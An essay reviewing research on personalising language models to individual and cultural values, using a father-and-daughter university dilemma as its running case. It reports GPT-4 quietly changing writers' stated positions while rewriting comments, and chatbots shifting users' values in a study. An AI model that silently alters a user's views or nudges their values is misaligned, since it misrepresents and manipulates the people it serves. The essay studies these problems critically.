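Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that consent should be informed and revocable, whether a company builds a user's profile from a questionnaire or infers it from behaviour. If a user withdraws consent, the company can quickly delete their personal weights, which it never needs to hold if the fitting runs on the user's own device, but it can't easily remove the influence of their choices on features that all users share.

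The same profile also makes a person easier to persuade. If the profile shows that Ana dislikes debt, a model can use it to give her better advice about a loan, but also to sell her an expensive insurance policy as a way of never owing anybody. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that no change to the method can separate the two uses, and that companies should at least tell users when content is tailored to their values. A notice alone wouldn't show Ana how the tailoring had changed the answer, so it would be more useful to let her see the untailored version too.

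OpenAI says its Model Spec commits it to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The company also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective. That promise covers OpenAI's own products but not the applications that other companies build on its models.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section in the October 2026 version on how a model may use memories, past conversations and information from tools. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives an example in which a user who has told the model about a pregnancy asks it to write a message suggesting a different restaurant to colleagues. The message should not mention the pregnancy. Mowshowitz adds that models should adapt to a user's history but not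 overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. These rules protect users from a model that discloses private information, which is a different problem from a company using the profile for its own ends.

### Where adaptation should stop

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models...*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) propose limits on personalization. The law sets the first limits, which no company or user can waive. Within the law, the company that provides the model adds its own restrictions and requirements. Users can then tailor whatever remains.

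OpenAI's rules have a similar structure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The October version is based on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

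Some of the defaults are easier to override than others. A model may adjust its tone and style to hints about what a user likes, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. In March, OpenAI explained that these more important defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Under this rule, a model that infers a user's politics shouldn't start slanting its account of the news, though the user could ask it to argue for one side. It's less clear whether the priorities in personal advice count as style or as something more important. If they count as something more important, a model could use a value profile from a questionnaire that the user fills in and switches on, but not one it silently inferred.

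These limits are easiest to apply when only the user stands to lose. But a father who puts tradition and obedience first might ask a model how to make his 19-year-old daughter turn down a place at a university abroad.

The law prohibits some kinds of help, such as drafting threats of violence, but allows many others. His own values favour helping him. The help he gets therefore depends almost entirely on the restrictions the company adds, and Kirk and colleagues' framework specifies who may write those restrictions but not what they should be.

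The argument from autonomy is more useful here, because it applies to the daughter as well. She's as entitled to live by her values as he is by his. A model can help him tell her his worries honestly, in terms that reflect what he cares about. It shouldn't write a fake letter from the university withdrawing the offer, because that would take the decision away from her. A threat to stop paying her rent is between these two cases. The money is his and she could still go, but the threat is meant to make her choice costly. For the angry email, OpenAI's approach is to raise concerns and then leave the decision to the user. That doesn't work well here, since most of the harm would fall on the daughter.

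Measures of personalisation would not detect this problem, because a model that helped the father in every way he wanted would score perfectly on predicting his preferences. LaCroix would still call it misaligned, since it serves one party at the expense of another. He also notes that the people most affected by a system often have the least power to correct it. The daughter isn't part of the conversation, and the model learns only from her father's feedback.

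Under the October Spec, a model should consider the daughter, because one of the Spec's five values is care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. How much this protects her depends on whether her father can override it. If it's an ordinary default, he can switch it off with an instruction, and the fathers most determined to control their daughters are the most likely to do so. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now lets users override another rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, that nobody could override before, although the change may make little practical difference.

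OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where they didn't, but its own staff still approve the final text. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so we would have to ask ChatGPT to find out what it would tell the father.

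## Who decides what a culture's values are, and should a model follow them?

The daughter in the last example may ask a model for help too. She is 19, has a place at a university abroad, and wants to know whether to accept it despite her family's objections. If the model tries to fit its advice to her culture, someone has to decide what that culture values. Even a perfect survey of what people in her country think about obedience would not settle whether she should obey. And if she fully shared her father's view, the model's developers would still have to decide whether there are norms it won't support for anyone.

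### Surveys, panels and governments

Surveys have the best claim to describe a whole country, since they use representative samples instead of relying on people who volunteer to speak for it. But a summary of the answers can hide a large minority. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports answers to a World Values Survey question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand 91% chose "never justified", compared with 23% in Tajikistan, where most people chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model fitted to the most common Tajik answer would treat some beatings as justifiable, and its users would not learn from it that nearly a quarter of the country disagrees.

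Surveys also group people by country, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that religious and linguistic communities often cross national borders. Kurds, for example, are a minority in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, so no national average describes them.

A panel of community members can explain what a norm means and when it applies, as the participants in Re3Culture did. But someone has to pick the panel, and its members can choose only among the answers they see. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* adds that managers and clients usually decide which values to prioritise, rather than the people paid to rate answers. The result also depends on how organisers divide people into groups. Suppose a panel gives three communities one vote each. If the organisers split one community into two branches with a vote each, its share of the vote rises from a third to a half,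 though nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn that this can happen in any system that weights viewpoints equally.

Governments have legal authority, and elected ones can say that people chose them. But they may write the dominant view into law, and they have reasons to leave out their opponents' views. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025) mentions the Chinese model DeepSeek as a case of deliberate political censorship.

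LaCroix warns that the people most affected by a system often have the least power to correct it, and this applies to all three sources. The daughter can't change her country's average, her community may not choose a 19-year-old woman for its panel, and her government may agree with her father.

I would use surveys to estimate how common a view is, panels to explain it, and the law to tell users what is legal where they live. A model could also describe the disagreement within a culture instead of picking one version of its values. Researchers have hardly tested this. In a review of work published up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study of whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a subgroup.

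### National models

Some governments and companies want their own AI model, often called a "sovereign" model, partly to reflect their culture. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes several such projects. India's BharatGen trains on Indian data to represent the country's many languages, and the developers of Singapore's SEA-LION claim that it embeds Southeast Asian cultural knowledge. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia present their projects as matters of national strategy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips for such projects, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

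To test claims like these, the researchers gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. This table compares some of the local models with GPT-4o:

| Questions | Local model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral 123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
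| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon Llama3 8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on the questions for its own country or region. A Swedish model built for the Nordic languages did far worse than GPT-4o on the Norwegian questions, and worse than the French and Chinese models. The researchers also tried to trick the models into giving unsafe answers, and concluded that developers of sovereign models had often neglected basic safety.

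The Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters, so their low scores may reflect their size more than their approach. HyperClovaX beat the large French and Chinese models on the Korean questions by at least 14 points, which suggests local training helped. All these models are now old, and none of the questions were about India or the Gulf states.

More importantly, the questions test knowledge. One asks which festival was not among the four major holidays of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and a model can answer that correctly without sharing any Korean values. Citizenship tests also cover what a government wants newcomers to know, so a high score partly means the model has learned the official account.

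Studies disagree about whether a model's origin affects the values it expresses. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that they reflected the values of the country where they were built, generally whatever the language of the prompt. But Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that most of eight models leaned towards American values by default. The models also matched Chinese values poorly when told to, although two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both findings could be true if Chinese models are closer to Chinese values than American models are, but still closer to American values than to Chinese ones. Either way, building a model in a country doesn't guarantee that it will express that country's values.

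### Treating a person as a typical member

Even a model with an accurate picture of the daughter's culture could go wrong by assuming that she is typical of it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studied what happens when a model speaks as a member of a group. The study compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, using 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

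For each identity, the researchers collected about 100 free-text answers per question from members of the group, from outsiders imitating a member, and from each model. They then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or to the imitations. For the question of what it is like to be such a person in America, they compared the answers of four models on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border.

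Wang and colleagues think this happens because text rarely identifies its author's group. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. Prompting with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. The effect was much weaker on tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

The models also flattened the groups, giving answers that varied less than those of real members on nearly every measure. For example, they often described being non-binary as having one's pronouns ignored, while some non-binary participants said pronouns were more complicated than that. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes answers more random, didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

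Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on the usual training penalty, which they say favors the most likely text. This is doubtful, because Jo used the same kind of penalty to bring a model closer to the full range of Americans' survey answers. Later training to give preferred answers seems a more likely cause, at least for the GPT models, which were especially flat.

A third problem would remain even if the answers were accurate. A prompt that mentions only someone's identity implies that the identity explains their opinions, which Wang and colleagues call essentialising. When they asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's post as a Black woman, it wrote "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis"; as a White man, it wrote "Hey buddy".

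More recent evidence shows that models can exaggerate the differences between countries as well as shrink them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models simulate 300 survey respondents per country. For each question, they measured how far each country's answers were from the average across all countries, then divided the result by the same measure for real people. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones.

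The scores ranged from 184% to 501% when the prompt gave only the respondent's country, and from 14% to 59% when it gave a detailed persona whose traits the researchers had drawn without regard to country. These scores exaggerate the errors because the measure rises roughly with the square of the difference. For example, when the researchers widened the real differences by half, the score rose to between 231% and 254%. Naming only the country therefore produced differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the real ones, while the detailed personas produced differences about 0.4 to 0.8 times as large.

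Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this flattening. The detailed personas had the lowest average error in six of eight comparisons, even though they always flattened the differences between countries the most. Real countries differ so little on these questions that removing every difference between them from the WVS data would create an error only 9% as large as a typical model's. The new score also misses some errors, since a model that swapped two countries' answers could still get 100%.

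These results are a reason to avoid bare labels, but describing people can still help. Luther and Brown found that naming a culture moved seven of their eight models closer to its values, though the models could still have exaggerated those values if their defaults were far from them to begin with. Descriptions work better when they contain data, as Dang and colleagues found for countries and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found for individuals. Wu and Bodhwani add that data on people's actual choices allow a system to treat two groups alike where they agree.

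So if the daughter mentions only her country, a model may overestimate how much people there value obedience and assume that she agrees with them. Her question is better evidence about her than her nationality is, because it shows that she is at least considering going.

### Should a model refuse some norms?

Relativists hold that moral standards are valid only within a culture, so outsiders have no neutral position from which to judge them. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association's executive board asked how a universal declaration of rights could be more than a statement of Western values. *Measuring the Machine* raises a similar worry about AI, arguing that turning any one ethical tradition, including "European human rights discourse", into a universal standard risks imposing dominant norms at the expense of other legitimate ones.

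This view has some merit, because a few American and Chinese companies now make models for much of the world. But relativism doesn't settle what a model should do when members of a culture disagree. Even if the daughter's culture determines the right answer, someone still has to choose between her father's version of that culture and hers. Relativism also doesn't require tolerance, since a culture's own standards may require imposing its values on others.

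The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends group rights without being a relativist. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that people need a secure culture in order to choose how to live, because it provides the options they choose from. He therefore supports measures that protect a minority from outsiders, such as language rights, but opposes a group's attempts to restrict its members' basic freedoms. He also thinks a liberal state should generally not force its principles on a national minority that rejects them, though outsiders may criticise the group and support reformers within it.

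Susan Moller Okin replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that this leaves many women unprotected. Much of the control over women happens at home, where there may be no formal rule to object to. The people who speak for a group are also often older men, so Okin wanted young women to take part in any negotiation over group rights. Critics such as the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin judged other women's religions from outside. Many women endorse traditions that outsiders consider oppressive, and a model that assumed they were all victims would be stereotyping them too.

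In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel tries to avoid choosing between moralities by looking for fair principles that people with different values could accept. He considers three ways of finding them. The first is to look for principles that different traditions already support for their own reasons, with human rights as a candidate. The second is to ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The third is to combine people's views through a democratic procedure such as voting.

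Human rights have wider support than the relativist objection implies. In 1948, 48 of the UN's 58 members voted for the Universal Declaration, eight abstained and none voted against, although much of Africa was still under colonial rule. States in Africa, the Arab world and Southeast Asia have since adopted charters that share much of the Declaration's core. There is less agreement about families, however. Saudi Arabia abstained in 1948 partly because of the article on marriage, and the African Charter includes a duty to respect one's parents at all times. The most widely supported principles may therefore be vaguest on family matters, where the daughter most needs them.

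### Do less Western answers violate human rights?

If the values of non-Western populations often conflicted with human rights, making models less Western would make their answers conflict with human rights more often. Zhou and colleagues looked for this trade-off in five models' answers to the WVS. Three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, judged all the answers, including their own. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three found that it violated an article of the Universal Declaration or of one of three regional charters. On a sample of 150 answers, these judgments matched human ones 91% of the time.

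The second column of this table gives the correlation between how closely a model's answers match a country's answers and whether that country is Western. The other columns give the share of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
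| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to give answers that violate human rights. Serious examples include answers from BLOOM and Llama 3 agreeing that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, and answers from BLOOM and GPT-3.5 agreeing that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

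But the trade-off depends on comparing them with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 leaned twice as far towards the West as Qwen, yet their violation rates under the Universal Declaration were almost the same. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also probably the most capable of the five, and that, rather than culture, could explain its low rates. The percentages move in steps of about 0.3 points, which implies roughly 350 answers per model, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM is only about 13 answers.

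Some of the answers counted as violations report repression without endorsing it. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. The study shows that particular norms, especially about women, can conflict with human rights, but it's weak evidence that less Western models are worse overall.

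### Advice for the daughter

Suppose most people in the daughter's country say in surveys that children should obey their parents. A model that followed the national average would advise her to stay at home. It would be treating other people's opinions as instructions to her, and would give the same advice to every young woman there, including those whose parents want them to go.

A strict relativist might accept that advice, but would first have to explain why her father's generation defines the culture and hers doesn't. Kymlicka's distinction supports the daughter, because keeping her at home restricts a member of the group without protecting the group from outsiders. His reluctance to impose liberal principles is also no reason for a model to refuse to help her, since answering her question doesn't impose anything on the community the way a state does when it changes the community's laws.

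Okin's argument implies that the model should go further and address what makes leaving difficult for the daughter. It could discuss with her scholarships, who holds her passport, and where to get help if her family threatens her. Under Gabriel's second approach, the model would follow the rule people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the father or the daughter. They would plausibly let a model help any adult understand her options and also help a parent argue honestly against those options. They might well choose a different rule if the daughter were 14.

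All of these positions except the strictest relativism allow the model to give her accurate information and leave the decision to her. They differ more on what the model should volunteer. If she asks only how to decline the place politely, Okin's view gives the model a reason to check that she wants to decline, but a defender of her community could reasonably find the question intrusive. Asking one short question about what she wants seems justified, because she could lose the place if the model guesses wrong.

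The model could also make the opposite mistake. In Jeripity Venkata's study, models' advice on arranged marriage and women's careers was much more individualist than national survey answers. Such a model might tell her to follow her dreams and hardly mention that she may lose her family's support, or that she may care about her duty to them as much as about her degree. Her culture matters here mainly because it helps the model judge what is likely to happen and which considerations she may want to weigh, but it is up to her how much weight to give each one.

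### Could one global model make values more alike?

A model that applied the same values everywhere might gradually change the values people express. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models narrow people's language, perspectives and reasoning towards the norms of the English-speaking world and other wealthy populations. The best evidence on values comes from Shahid and colleagues, who worked with 465 people in India and the United States.

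Participants wrote comments in online discussions about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote them to be more constructive. The instructions told it the writer's country and position. The researchers then labelled the values in 336 pairs of comments, with GPT-4 making a first attempt and two of the researchers correcting it. The table gives each value's share of all the values expressed:

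| Value | People's comments | GPT-4's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Benevolence (concern for others' welfare) | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Universalism (equality and social justice) | 29.6% | 42.7% |

The Indian and American comments also became more alike on universalism. Its share rose from 27.1% to 43.7% in the Indian comments and from 32.4% to 41.7% in the American ones, so the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and the Indian share ended up higher.

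The researchers asked for some of this shift when they told GPT-4 that constructive comments are respectful and balanced. A less hostile comment about Muslims will naturally express more tolerance. But GPT-4 often changed the writer's position too. When it changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, the position became more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that legalising gay marriage would harm India's culture, and GPT-4 rewrote the comment to say that it wouldn't necessarily do so.

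GPT-4 attributed the new position to a person who disagreed with it, so even someone who thinks that position is better should object. If a model's makers don't want it to argue against same-sex marriage, the model can openly decline. The daughter could have the same problem if she asked a model to polish a letter to her father and it quietly removed what she had written about duty.

Other participants then chose which version of a comment better matched their own values, without knowing how the comments had been written. About 60% of choices in each country favoured GPT-4's version. Among Americans who opposed same-sex marriage, however, 56.9% favoured the human one. Anyone looking only at the overall preference would therefore miss that the rewritten comments misrepresented some people's views.

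*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether AI models can change what people value, as distinct from what they write, in a study of 200 American adults. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed considerations written by AI. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. Afterwards, those who had used a model gave more weight to personal interests, mainly achievement and power, than the control group did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale of Schwartz's questionnaire, and it had almost vanished by the next task.

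This shift differed in direction from GPT-4's edits, which had emphasised other people's welfare. Rahman and colleagues also detected no convergence between participants, either in their values or in the advice they wrote. People can all shift in the same direction and still differ from one another as much as before. But each participant had only one conversation, and all lived in the same country, so the study can't show whether years of using the same few models would make Indians and Americans more alike.
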